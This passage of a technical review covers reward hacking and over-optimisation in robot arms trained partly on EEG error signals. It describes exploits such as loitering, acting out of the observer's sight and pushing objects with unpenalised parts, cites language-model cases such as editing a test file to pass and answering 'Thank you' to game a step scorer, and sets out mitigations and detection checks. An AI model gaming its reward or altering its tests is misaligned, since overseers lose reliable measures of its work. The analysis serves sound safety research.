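A designer could keep the action bias permanently, but it accounts for only the next step. Suppose the arm reaches a fork where the close route takes 50 more steps and the wide one takes 60. With γ = 0.99 and a success reward of 1, the close route is worth 0.058 more. If the observer reacts at the fork, with p = 0.7 for the close route and 0.2 for the wide one, a bias weight of 0.3 favours the wide route by 0.15, which outweighs the 0.058. But people are more likely to react when the gripper is already beside the bottle. The bias then comes too late for the arm to take the wide route, whereas a human term in the reward would lower the value of the close route back at the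 fork.

Early guidance may not reliably leave a lasting preference, even when two routes earn the same task reward and the agent has no reason to switch. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared about 40,000 human corrections with what the trained policies would have done in the same states. The policies would often have chosen a different action, which the researchers attribute to tasks with more than one solution, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. The person had repeatedly shown the robot one way, and the robot had settled on another that earned the same reward.

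## How the combined reward can be gamed

The combined reward is a *proxy reward*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. The person at the table wants the can in its place and the other objects left alone, but the arm is trained to increase a number computed from a success signal, a contact check and a decoder's output. This training helps the person only as long as a higher number means a result closer to what the person wants.

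### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define the problem by comparing policies. Let J_proxy(π) be the expected return of policy π under the proxy, and J_true(π) its expected return under what the person wants. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

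A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the score while making the outcome worse. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe, because no set of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

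Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise one reward while lowering the other. They proved that if the agent can choose any probabilities for its actions, two rewards are always hackable unless they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The combined reward is therefore almost certainly a hackable proxy for the intended goal. However, the definition requires only that such a pair of policies exist, so it can't predict whether training will move from one to the other.

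*Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking if the policy was optimised for the proxy reward and has a lower true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. For the can task, a natural base policy would be that of an arm trained on the task reward alone.

*Over-optimisation* means that the proxy keeps rising during training after the intended outcome has stopped improving or begun to get worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term only for the stage at which the true reward falls as the proxy rises. None of these terms implies that the agent intends to cheat, since training simply makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

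### What happens when training pushes a proxy too far

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this course in language models. Human judgements are expensive, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of the person, and smaller proxy models learned from its choices. As training against a proxy continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

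gold score = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are fitted constants and d measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from its starting point. (It is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence.) The peak comes at log d = a/b − 1, and the score is back at its starting level at log d = a/b. By this formula, training that goes about 2.7 times as far as the peak loses everything it had gained. Proxies trained on more data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation.

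Random noise alone would not produce such a fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true score then rises by a fixed share of each rise in the proxy:

share = variance of true score / (variance of true score + variance of noise)

If the true reward and the proxy's error have equal variances, half of an apparent gain is real on average, so a higher proxy score still means a better expected outcome. For the expected outcome to get worse as the proxy score rises, there must be some other kind of error, such as one that depends on what the agent does.

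Robots trained on learned rewards show the same problem in a less visible form. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open a middle drawer. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from video frames whether a robot has carried out a written instruction. Before this training, the robot succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1 per cent. Training raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the reward instead came from the simulator's record of completion, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

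The trained policies behaved similarly on a real arm. Over 120 trials per condition, the wrong-drawer failure rate was 8.3 per cent before training, 24.2 per cent after training on Robometer and 10.0 per cent after training on completion.

Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Wrong-drawer failures scored well above the overall average because most other failures achieved little and scored low. In the model that Luo and colleagues use, training multiplies each behaviour's frequency by a factor proportional to e^(r/τ), where r is the behaviour's reward and a smaller τ means stronger optimisation. If every attempt earned the average for its type and τ were 0.5, successes would rise from 17 to 30 per cent of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 per cent. A bad behaviour can therefore spread even if the reward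 model scores it below success, as long as it scores above the average of the behaviour it replaces.

The usual checks did not reveal this. Robometer separated successes from all failures with an AUC of 0.85, and the success rate was rising. But Robometer's AUC for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures was only 0.54, barely above chance. In a version with stronger optimisation, where training chose among 24 fixed noise inputs to the policy, wrong-drawer failures replaced successes and the success rate fell in both runs.

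The same rule should apply to an arm trained on brain signals. Most of its early movements are poor, so any behaviour that triggers fewer error signals than those movements will become more common, whether or not it delivers the can.

Language models also exploit rewards. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that handle images and text, whose reward can rise without their performing the task any better. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted detectable shortcuts in text games and found that most models used them more often as the games got harder.

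### Live observers, learned predictors and recordings

What an agent can exploit depends on the source of its human term. A live observer may become bored, get used to mistakes or look away, so the agent's behaviour can change how the person reacts. The gesture experiment by Kim, Kirchner and colleagues used live observers, and so did *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* (Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues, 2015), in which 12 people watched a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real one. Only the observer knew the target, and the decoded ErrP was the only reward. In runs of 100 moves, the devices reached 12 to 13 targets on average, compared with about 2.3 for random movement. Their behaviour followed the observers' aims and showed no sign of gaming, but the runs were short and each device had only a few possible positions and movements.

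Boredom doesn't affect a learned predictor, but its mistakes are repeatable. A live decoder's random misreadings average out over many visits to a situation, whereas a network that overrates the situation will do so every time the agent returns to it. The main method of Xu and colleagues and the driving reward of Zhuang and colleagues both use learned predictors. In Knox and Stone's work with models of trainers' key presses, agents exploited such a weakness by moving in loops that earned more reward than reaching the goal.

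The reward formulas in the two EEG studies limit how much an agent can gain by exploiting errors in the predictor. Zhuang and colleagues' human term is never positive, and neither is the part of Xu and colleagues' reward that can change the best policy. The agent can therefore avoid a penalty in either predictor's blind spots, but it can't accumulate reward there.

Kim and colleagues replayed EEG recordings, as did *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, and Santaniello and colleagues replayed blood-oxygen recordings. Recordings can't react to the agent, so the arm could not startle the observers, tire them or block their view. In the two EEG experiments, it could at most have exploited flaws in how the software matched recordings to movements, or collected more human reward by changing how long its episodes lasted.

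It is harder to tell whether the agent could have influenced the viewer in Xu and colleagues' "full access" method, which uses a reaction to every move. The published curves average ten training runs per viewer, which would have taken each viewer nearly nine hours to watch, yet each spent less than 15 minutes on a game. Most of the reactions therefore probably came from recordings matched to the agent's moves, in which case the agent could not have influenced the viewer.

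### How expectation and fatigue change the response

An agent could weaken a live observer's reactions to its mistakes by making many of them. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviews evidence that ErrPs arise when an outcome differs from what the person expected. Someone who has just seen the arm make ten mistakes may therefore expect another and react less to it.

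Suppose the agent loses one point per alarm, and the decoder raises false alarms for 30 per cent of correct movements. It detects 70 per cent of errors when errors are rare, but only 35 per cent when the observer has come to expect them. The average penalty per movement is:

20 per cent errors: 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.38

80 per cent errors: 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.34

The worse arm loses fewer points. It would still have some incentive to improve, because it loses an average of 0.35 points for each error and 0.30 for each correct movement. But that gap of 0.05 is an eighth of the gap when errors are rare. An arm that starts out making many errors is more likely to get very little guidance than to learn to make errors deliberately.

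Published results suggest a milder effect than the one in this example. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe two experiments with error rates of 40 and 50 per cent, in which the ErrPs resembled those at lower error rates but were smaller. *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface* fixed the error rate of a spelling system at 20 per cent because the literature strongly implies that clear ErrPs require infrequent errors.

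Iturrate and colleagues' experiment is some evidence against a large effect. Their devices started with random movements, so about half of the cursor's first moves were wrong. The error rate fell as the cursor learned, but decoding accuracy did not change significantly, averaging 73 to 74 per cent. If the decoder recognised correct moves equally well throughout, it must have detected errors about as well as correct moves even when errors were common. Accuracy late in a run is a much weaker measure of error detection, because few errors remain. The experiment had 12 participants, so it could also have missed a moderate change. None of these experiments covers the 80 per cent error rate in the example, though that rate may be realistic for an untrained arm.

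Fatigue could also reduce the penalty even if the arm hasn't improved. *Sustained Attention is Associated with Error Processing Impairment* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2015) compared 20 people who did an hour-long vigilance test with 21 who did not. Mental fatigue reduced the negative dip in brain activity that follows a person's own mistake. The study didn't test reactions to a robot's mistakes, but Chavarriaga and colleagues report that ErrPs depend on attention and are smaller when people only monitor a device than when they control it.

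If the observer tires and the average p drifts from 0.45 to 0.35, the human term 0.5 − p averages 0.1 higher per step. With α = 0.3, an episode of 1,000 steps then earns 30 more points before discounting, even if the arm moves exactly as before. This increase would look like learning on a plot of the composite return.

### Routes to a high score without good behaviour

**Staying still.** Xu and colleagues' decoders were slightly worse at detecting errors when the agent wrongly stayed put than when it moved to a wrong cell. Nine of the ten state-action pairs with the highest detection accuracy, including the top five, involved wrong moves. But the decoders flagged correct moves as errors only about 30 per cent of the time, so a correct move was still a far better choice than staying put.

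A motionless arm would probably be harder to detect than a stuck agent in the maze game, which blinked on the screen when it walked into a wall and so gave the viewer something to react to. An arm hovering over the table gives no such cue, so the decoder may assign the same low p to hovering as to good movement, in which case the agent benefits from loitering.

A robot could avoid negative feedback by making mistakes where the observer isn't looking. An observer watching the gripper may not see the elbow push the cereal box, and an unseen mistake can't trigger a reaction. Skalse and colleagues cite a case in which a robot fooled the reward model by placing itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. Nobody has reported the same behaviour with ErrPs, but the incentive would be similar.

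A learned predictor can also have a restricted view. Zhuang and colleagues' network received images from a front-facing camera with a 90-degree field of view. In the braking task, another car followed close behind, out of the camera's view, so the predictor could not penalise the agent for braking so hard that the following car nearly hit it. They also discarded trials in which eye tracking showed that the driver wasn't focusing on the car. This gives cleaner training data, but the predictor learns nothing about what inattentive drivers miss.

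**Reaching unfamiliar situations.** A decoder or predictor is least reliable on input unlike its training data, and an agent that explores will produce such input. Zhuang and colleagues measured drivers' responses when the car ahead braked, but used the resulting predictor at every step of training, including many steps that involved no braking. Xu and colleagues' network learned from at most 20 watched games, so it had no labels showing which moves a viewer would approve of in cells those games didn't visit.

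A reward model can also make mistakes in familiar situations if its training data didn't require it to learn the right distinction. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores for opening the middle one. It detected that a drawer was opening but didn't distinguish which drawer the instruction named.

**Triggering the wrong signal.** People follow a moving robot with their eyes, and eye movements create voltages that EEG electrodes pick up. If wrong movements in the training data mostly go left, the decoder may learn to detect glances to the left. An arm could then avoid the penalty by approaching everything from the other side. Chavarriaga and colleagues warn of this confound, but the studies they review consistently found it had little influence. Iturrate and colleagues tested whether their classifier could tell directions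 apart when the observer's judgement was the same. It scored between 49 and 52 per cent, no better than chance. Kim and colleagues report no such check, but it would matter less for them because the eye movements in their recordings were unrelated to the arm.

**Touching objects with unpenalised parts of the arm.** Kim and colleagues penalised only contact between the gripper and the obstacles. Suppose the arm can deliver the can in 100 steps by pushing the cereal box aside with its forearm, or in 120 steps without touching anything. With γ = 0.99 and a success reward of 1, the first route has a discounted return of 0.370 and the second 0.302. If the decoder stays neutral at p = 0.5, the composite reward favours pushing the box. Feedback from a live observer who saw the box move might reverse that preference, but feedback recorded while someone watched a robot turn its head cannot reverse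 it.

### When the task terms catch the failure

The success reward and the collision penalty don't depend on anyone's attention, so they can correct some errors in the human feedback term. The table shows what they would register for each way of gaming the reward, and whether anyone has observed an agent doing it.

| Route | What the task terms register | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Looping or hovering to collect reward | Late or missing success | Observed with models of key presses; inferred for ErrPs |
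| Staying still | Missing success, but no collision | Weaker detection measured in a game; exploitation inferred |
| Acting out of sight | Contact, if the penalty covers that part | Observed with a camera-based reward model; inferred for ErrPs |
| Reaching situations the model misjudges | Often a missing success | Observed with learned visual rewards; inferred for ErrPs |
| Triggering favourable eye movements | Nothing, if the can still arrives | Inferred; one decoder tested and found unaffected |
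| Touching objects with unpenalised parts | Nothing | Inferred from the penalty rule |
| Weakening the observer's reactions | More failures, if the arm errs more | Changes in ErrPs measured; exploitation inferred |

A missing success corrects the agent only if the success reward is large enough. Luo and colleagues' averages give an idea of the size. Suppose the drawer robot had received R for opening the right drawer, plus α times Robometer's score. Opening the wrong drawer would earn 0.61α on average. The average over all attempts would be 0.32α + 0.172R, because 17.2 per cent of them succeeded. Wrong-drawer failures would at first become more common if

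0.61α > 0.32α + 0.172R, that is, if α > 0.59R

So a weight below about 0.6 times the success reward would have stopped them from spreading. But this limit depends on how often the robot succeeds. If it succeeded in only 1 per cent of attempts and the average scores stayed the same, the limit would drop to about 0.03 times the success reward. The success reward therefore gives the least protection early in a sparse task, when the agent relies most on the human term.

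The collision penalty still works when the observer looks away, because the simulator registers the contact. The human term can catch a near miss that involves no contact. Neither term catches the forearm pushing a box while the observer is watching the gripper. Both terms together miss much more when the human feedback comes from replayed recordings, because the human term can then reflect an event on the table only if the rule for choosing recordings takes that event into account.

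An evaluation can miss the same failures as the reward. If Kim and colleagues' tests used the same definition of collision as their training reward, they would have recorded no collisions for an arm that shoved objects with its forearm. Luo and colleagues avoided a similar gap by counting wrong-drawer openings even when the robot also opened the right drawer. Counted this way, wrong-drawer openings rose by 15.7 points after training on Robometer, compared with 10.9 when only failed attempts counted.

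### What the fall at α = 0.5 could mean

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* attributes the low success rate at α = 0.5 to decoder noise and excessive caution. Over-optimisation of the human-feedback term is a third possibility, and it fits the timing, because performance at the higher weights improved early and then levelled off or declined. By the standard in *Correlated Proxies*, the α = 0.5 arm was reward hacking if its true performance was worse than that of the arm trained on the task reward alone. Its success rate was lower, but that difference could be due to chance. If it did game the reward, it must have exploited the way recordings were matched to movements or prolonged its episodes.

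The return was also lower at α = 0.5, and what this implies depends on whether the return included the human term. If it did, the arm was failing to maximise the reward it trained on, which points to a learning problem such as noise. If the return covered only success and collisions, the arm may have been collecting more and more human reward while delivering fewer objects.

The researchers could check for over-optimisation by plotting the success rate and the unweighted human term separately throughout training. If the arm were over-optimising, the human term would keep rising while success fell. If neither rose, noise would be the more likely problem. A cautious arm could produce the same two curves as an arm that games the reward, so the researchers would also need new viewers to judge videos of the arm's movements. Those viewers would probably approve of an arm that gives the obstacles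 more room and still finishes when it can, and object to one that hovers beside the goal.

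## Ways to limit over-optimisation

Suppose each episode lasts 1,000 steps, a delivery earns 10 points once, and the human term is 1 − p, weighted by α = 0.1. In one episode, the arm carries the can smoothly around the table and never puts it down. The decoder gives an average p of 0.2, so the human term adds 80 points. In another, the arm delivers the can with jerky movements and an average p of 0.4, earning 60 points from the human term and 10 for success. Without discounting, the plain sum is 80 points for the failure and 70 for the success. Changing the human term to 0.5 − p lowers both totals by 50 points, so the failure still scores 10 points more.

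| Rule | Smooth failure | Clumsy success |
|---|---|---|
| Add the two rewards | 80 | 70 |
| Pay the human term only if there is no collision | 80 | 70 |
| Pay the human term only if the arm succeeds | 0 | 70 |
| Average the human term over the episode, for at most 4 points | 3.2 | 12.4 |
| Rank by success, and let the human term add or subtract up to 0.1 | at most 0.1 | at least 0.9 |

### Bounding the human term

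A limit on the human-feedback reward must apply to the whole episode, not just to each step, to stop pleasing movement from outweighing task success. The term 1 − p never exceeds 1, but with α = 0.1 it can still add up to 100 points over 1,000 steps. If the highest and lowest possible totals from human feedback differ by less than the success reward, every successful episode scores higher than every failed one.

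Averaging the human term and capping it at 4 points weakens its guidance. In episodes of fixed length, this is the same as lowering α from 0.1 to 0.004, so a movement with p = 0.2 receives only 0.002 more reward than one with p = 0.7. The designer could instead raise the success reward above 100, but the critic would then have to learn from rare and very large rewards. Discounting also weakens the guarantee, because it shrinks the reward for a late delivery, while the agent receives the human term from the start.

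The closest test of summed step rewards comes from language models. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (*Stop Summation*, 2025) trained models on mathematics problems with a process reward model, which scores each step of a written solution. When they used the sum of these scores as the reward, training collapsed after 25 updates. Steps that planned a solution scored better than steps that attempted one, so the sum favoured planning without solving. Training collapsed just as early when they also rewarded correct final answers on a tenth of the problems.

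Cheng and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to summing the step scores, because the range of the sum grows with the number of steps. They replaced the sum with the lowest score among the remaining steps, so that extra good steps earned nothing. Training then stayed stable until update 270, when the process reward rose and the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you" or with nothing, which the reward model scored highly. A motionless robot arm that draws no error signals would be a similar case. Training stayed stable when they combined the lowest-score rule with rewards for correct answers on a tenth of the problems.

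The lowest-score rule would work badly with a brain decoder. If 30 per cent of correct movements trigger false alarms, an arm that makes ten faultless movements has less than a 3 per cent chance of triggering none. The lowest score would then mostly reflect noise. An average over the episode is also bounded, and random mistakes affect it less.

### Paying the human term only for good outcomes

Withholding the human-feedback term after a collision stops the arm from making up for the collision with pleasing movement elsewhere. It doesn't prevent hovering, because a hovering arm touches no objects. It also removes human guidance from every episode with a collision, which may be half of all episodes early in training.

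This rule can even encourage crashing if the human term is usually negative, because a single collision would erase the whole episode's negative human reward and leave only the collision penalty. The human term therefore has to be zero or positive, as 1 − p is, but a positive term rewards the agent for delaying success if success ends the episode.

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) reached the same condition for language models. They multiplied a correctness score of 0 or 1 by a second score for how closely the answer resembled a set of demonstrations. They point out that a negative second score would make the model lose reward for being correct.

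One of their experiments shows why multiplying the two scores can work better than adding them. The model had to combine a few numbers to reach a target, then return a solution file and an unchanged copy of the file that tested it. It could cheat by editing the test file. If the cheat is recognised, adding the scores still gives about 1 point, because the edited test reports success, while multiplying them gives almost nothing. In the experiment, only multiplying discouraged cheating. The choice made little difference in a second task, fixing faulty programs, where the two scores conflicted less.

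For the can task, the equivalent rule would add the human term to the reward only after the arm delivers the can. An arm that has never delivered the can would then receive no human reward, although the human term was added mainly to guide such an arm.

A model can learn to exploit even a small bonus that depends on success. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studied requests with a checkable condition, such as including exactly five numbers. A model can pass this check with a list of numbers that doesn't answer the request. The researchers therefore added a bonus of at most 0.1 for responses that the original model rated as likely answers to the request, and gave it only if the response met at least one condition. A small model learned to write long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Its average response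 grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens (word fragments), and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91 out of 10.

One remedy gives a response a fixed bonus only if its likelihood falls within a set range. The lower limit is the likelihood of the original model's answer to the request with the condition, and the upper limit is the likelihood of its answer without the condition. A response above the upper limit gets no bonus. With this method, quality stayed at 4.01, and the share of responses that met their conditions rose from 22 to 29 per cent. Training only on whether responses met their conditions raised that share to 41 per cent, but quality fell to 2.16.

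A designer could do the same for an arm by adding a bonus to the reward when the average p is in the range that viewers produce for ordinary good deliveries. An implausibly low p would earn no bonus, but an arm that really pleased its viewers more than usual would also lose it.

### Ranking success above the human term

Ranking keeps the human signal in failed episodes without letting it promote them above successes. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, tested this on mathematics problems with a method called HERO:

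1. The language model writes several answers to the same problem, eight in the main experiments.
2. A program marks each answer right or wrong, and a learned reward model scores it.
3. HERO rescales the scores separately among the right answers and among the wrong ones. The lowest score in each group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Call the rescaled score u.
4. It computes the reward from u and a small constant c:

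   wrong answer: −c + 2cu

   right answer: 1 − c + 2cu

5. It multiplies these rewards by a weight for the problem, which is larger when the reward model's scores vary more between answers.

With c = 0.05, wrong answers score between −0.05 and 0.05, and right answers between 0.95 and 1.05. Any c below 0.5 keeps every right answer's score above every wrong one's. The ranges matter most when all eight answers to a problem are wrong, because the training algorithm learns by comparing those answers and would learn nothing from eight identical scores. Tao and colleagues found that grading the wrong answers helped more than grading the right ones, which is encouraging for an arm that mostly fails.

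They also tried adding the two rewards at three different weights, which gained almost nothing over the program's marks alone. On 250 problems with answers that are hard to check, the sums scored between 60.2 and 61.4 per cent, the marks alone 61.0 and HERO 73.2. On problems with easily checked answers, the sums scored between 55.9 and 58.7, the marks alone 58.3 and HERO 62.0. HERO without the problem weights still scored 69.4 and 60.8 on the two sets respectively, so most of its lead came from the bands.

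Those models had trained on problems with easily checked answers. When the training problems were also hard to check, HERO's lead was smaller. HERO averaged 56.5 on the hard-to-check tests, while two methods that used another language model as the checker scored 54.0 and 54.5. With about 1,000 test problems, a gap of two points could be due to chance.

Rescaling stretches the scores to fill the band even when they differ only by noise, which would matter more with EEG. Among equally good failures, the decoder's random mistakes would determine which ones the arm learns from. The problem weights could make this worse, because noisy scores vary more.

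Ranking also limits how far the arm's success rate can fall for the sake of the person's comfort. With a band 0.1 wide, it will never fall by more than 10 percentage points to keep the arm further from the bottle. The designer must decide where collisions belong in the order, for instance whether a delivery that knocks over the bottle should rank above a failed delivery that touches nothing.

### Penalising known tricks

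Another approach is to subtract reward for particular kinds of gaming. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, did this for medical multiple-choice questions. The models had to reason in a marked section and then answer, but they sometimes put a bare answer in that section or did their reasoning outside it. The reward was

correctness − 0.5 × (penalty for a bare answer) − 0.3 × (penalty for text before the section)

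The penalties cut the share of a Qwen model's responses with one of these faults from 23 to 5 per cent on familiar questions and from 45 to 20 per cent on unfamiliar ones. For a Llama model, the share fell from 11 to 6 per cent on familiar questions but rose from 32 to 36 per cent on unfamiliar ones. With 200 questions per test, that rise could be due to chance.

Bin Tarek and Beheshti measured the faults with the same kinds of detector that set the penalties, so they would not have counted any new kind of fault. Similarly, a penalty for forearm contact could stop the arm from pushing the cereal box with its forearm, but the arm might then push the box with the can.

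### Penalising disagreement among decoders

If several decoders judge the same movement and disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the system can lower the reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the common rules for doing this from one formula:

cautious reward = −κ log(average of e^(−r/κ))

Here r is each decoder's reward, and a smaller κ means more caution. If two decoders give 0.4 and −0.2, a very large κ gives their mean, 0.1. A κ of 0.3 gives −0.03, and a κ near zero gives the lower value, −0.2.

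Training several decoders and combining their outputs cautiously, for example by using the lowest reward any of them predicts, makes it harder for the arm to profit from one decoder's mistake. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using several reward models almost always worked better than using one. During reinforcement learning, cautious rules like this reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original language model.

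None of these rules can correct a mistake that all the decoders share. If every decoder gives p = 0.2 while the arm hovers, there is no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that language models still exploited errors common to every reward model in a group. More varied groups did better but did not eliminate the problem. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) adds that when the reward models share a bias, a larger group only brings training closer to the policy that is best for their biased average.

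Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that scores alone can't reveal a shared error, so detecting one requires outside evidence of quality. They also use a formula for how many independent judges a group is worth. If J judges make errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, the number is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Four of their language-model judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation (ρ) of about 0.56. At that correlation, 12 decoders would count as 1.7 independent ones, and adding more would never raise the figure above 1.8. The decoders in the can experiment may be at least as closely correlated, because any two of them learned from ten of the same people. Several decoders reading one person's EEG are also all affected by that person's blinks and lapses of attention. Recording several viewers would give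 more independent evidence but take up the time of more people.

The penalty also discourages exploration, because decoders tend to disagree most about unfamiliar movements. It lowers the reward at each step, which can encourage the agent to end the episode early. A plain average of the decoders' outputs avoids both problems and may be enough. When Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each problem, none of the cautious or weighted rules they tested led to clearly better choices than the average. That test was small, and the model that wrote the answers was right only 3 per cent of the time.

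*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward when human annotators disagree and when the model is uncertain, though its three annotators were simulated. Disagreement between real viewers would need careful handling, because it may reflect different preferences about clearance rather than a decoding mistake.

### Collecting fresh reactions

Damani and colleagues retrained their second score throughout so that it would stay reliable as the policy changed. The score came from a *discriminator*, a network trained to distinguish the model's current answers from the demonstrations. When a trick became common, the discriminator could learn to recognise it and lower its reward.

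With the discriminator, cheating in the number task rose briefly around update 30 and then fell to about 1 per cent. It stayed above 96 per cent in models trained on the flawed test alone, even with a penalty for drifting from their starting point. The discriminator also raised true accuracy from 20 to 60 per cent, although a tenth of the demonstrations contained the same cheat. The method needs mostly good examples. Damani and colleagues reduced its instability but did not eliminate it. In another task, the discriminator relied heavily on length when it was given whole stories.

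For an arm, the equivalent is to show people its current behaviour and retrain the predictor on their reactions. Clips with the highest predicted reward are probably the most useful, since errors there influence training most. The drawback is the viewing time. In the maze study by Xu and colleagues, watching four sets of 20 games would take as long as reacting to every move during training, which the method was meant to avoid.

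New EEG recordings are also harder to use for retraining than new text. Researchers can label text for the discriminator with certainty because they know which answers came from the model, but a new EEG recording has no label for whether the viewer saw an error. If the old decoder supplies the labels, retraining repeats its mistakes, so viewers have to state their judgement for at least some clips. Errors also become rarer as the arm improves. At a 5 per cent error rate, 500 new movements would contain only 25 errors.

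Kim and colleagues kept their decoder fixed but suggest updating it occasionally as a person's responses change. Each update would make the human rewards already in the replay buffer out of date.

### What changes on a robot

HERO and the discriminator score a finished answer, whereas an ErrP follows a particular movement. Combining those reactions into one score per episode allows ranking but loses which movement caused each reaction. One untested compromise would add the human term to the reward at each step, then subtract the sum of those terms at the end of the episode and add the ranked reward. Without discounting, the return would equal the ranked reward, but the arm would still get early guidance. The critic would need the running total as an input to predict the final adjustment.

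HERO's comparisons also require several attempts from the same starting position. A simulator can reset the table instantly, but in a physical setup someone has to put the can and bottle back. Human reactions are less repeatable than a fixed reward model's scores, which makes attempts harder to compare.

Physical contact matters most because a robot can learn from a collision only after hitting something, whereas a developer can discard a bad answer. Changing the reward can make later collisions less common, but training still needs limits on speed and force, even if the average number of collisions is also constrained.

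### Detecting over-optimisation

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, argue that no one can tell whether a rising reward is a hack without measuring the true objective. They built a task in which they could calculate that objective exactly and trained language models on flawed versions. They could predict which kind of failure would follow by auditing the flawed checker and running a short trial to see how often its reward reached the maximum.

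Researchers could audit a robot arm's reward in a similar way with little effort. Before training, they could record a careful delivery, a clumsy one, a long hover and a shove with the forearm, then check whether the composite reward ranks them correctly.

Training logs should record success, collisions and the unweighted human term separately, because a learned reward can rise while task performance falls. When Tao and colleagues trained on a learned reward alone, using problems that were hard to check, the average reward climbed from below 5 to above 30 in the first 100 updates. Accuracy on a separate test fell from about 75 per cent at update 50 to below 20 per cent at update 100.

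The most informative measures are those left out of the training reward. For the can task, these could include the smallest distance to each obstacle, the peak force on any part of the arm, how far the other objects moved and how long the arm waited before releasing the can. It also helps to look at successful episodes separately. Yoon and colleagues examined responses that failed the check before training and passed it afterwards. The quality of these responses fell by an average of 2.05 points under training on the check alone, a loss that could not be seen in the pass rate.

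Showing the viewer the same few reference clips throughout training can distinguish a change in the arm's behaviour from a change in the viewer. If the average p for these clips drifts, the viewer's reactions or the EEG recording has changed.

| Human term | Success | Other measures | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Clearance increases | The arm is learning what viewers want |
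| Rises | Falls | Long waits near the goal | Loitering to collect human reward |
| Rises | Falls | Less movement, fewer collisions | Staying still or too much caution |
| Flat | Flat or falls | Similar p for good and bad movements | Decoder noise, or a signal unrelated to the arm |
| Rises | Rises | Objects move, but few recorded collisions | Contact that the penalty doesn't cover |
| Rises | Flat | p falls for the reference clips | A change in the viewer or the recording |

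*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* has no separate curve for the human term, so its result at α = 0.5 fits several rows of the table.

A sweep over α shows whether a result depends on one particular setting. It should include α = 0 and continue past the weight at which performance starts to fall. Yoon and colleagues varied the size of their banded bonus from 0.001 to 1, and quality stayed near its original level across this range. A sweep also needs enough runs at each weight. If success rates have a standard deviation of 0.4 across runs, it takes about 57 runs per weight for a difference of 0.15 to reach twice its standard error.

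The most direct check is to ask new viewers which arm they prefer. They could watch pairs of videos from the same starting position, one of an arm trained with the human term and one of an arm trained without it. They shouldn't know which is which, and they don't need to wear electrodes. With 100 independent comparisons, a split of 60 to 40 would be two standard errors from even. If the viewers also mark the moments when the arm did something wrong, researchers can compare those marks with the predicted errors to find mistakes the reward doesn't capture.
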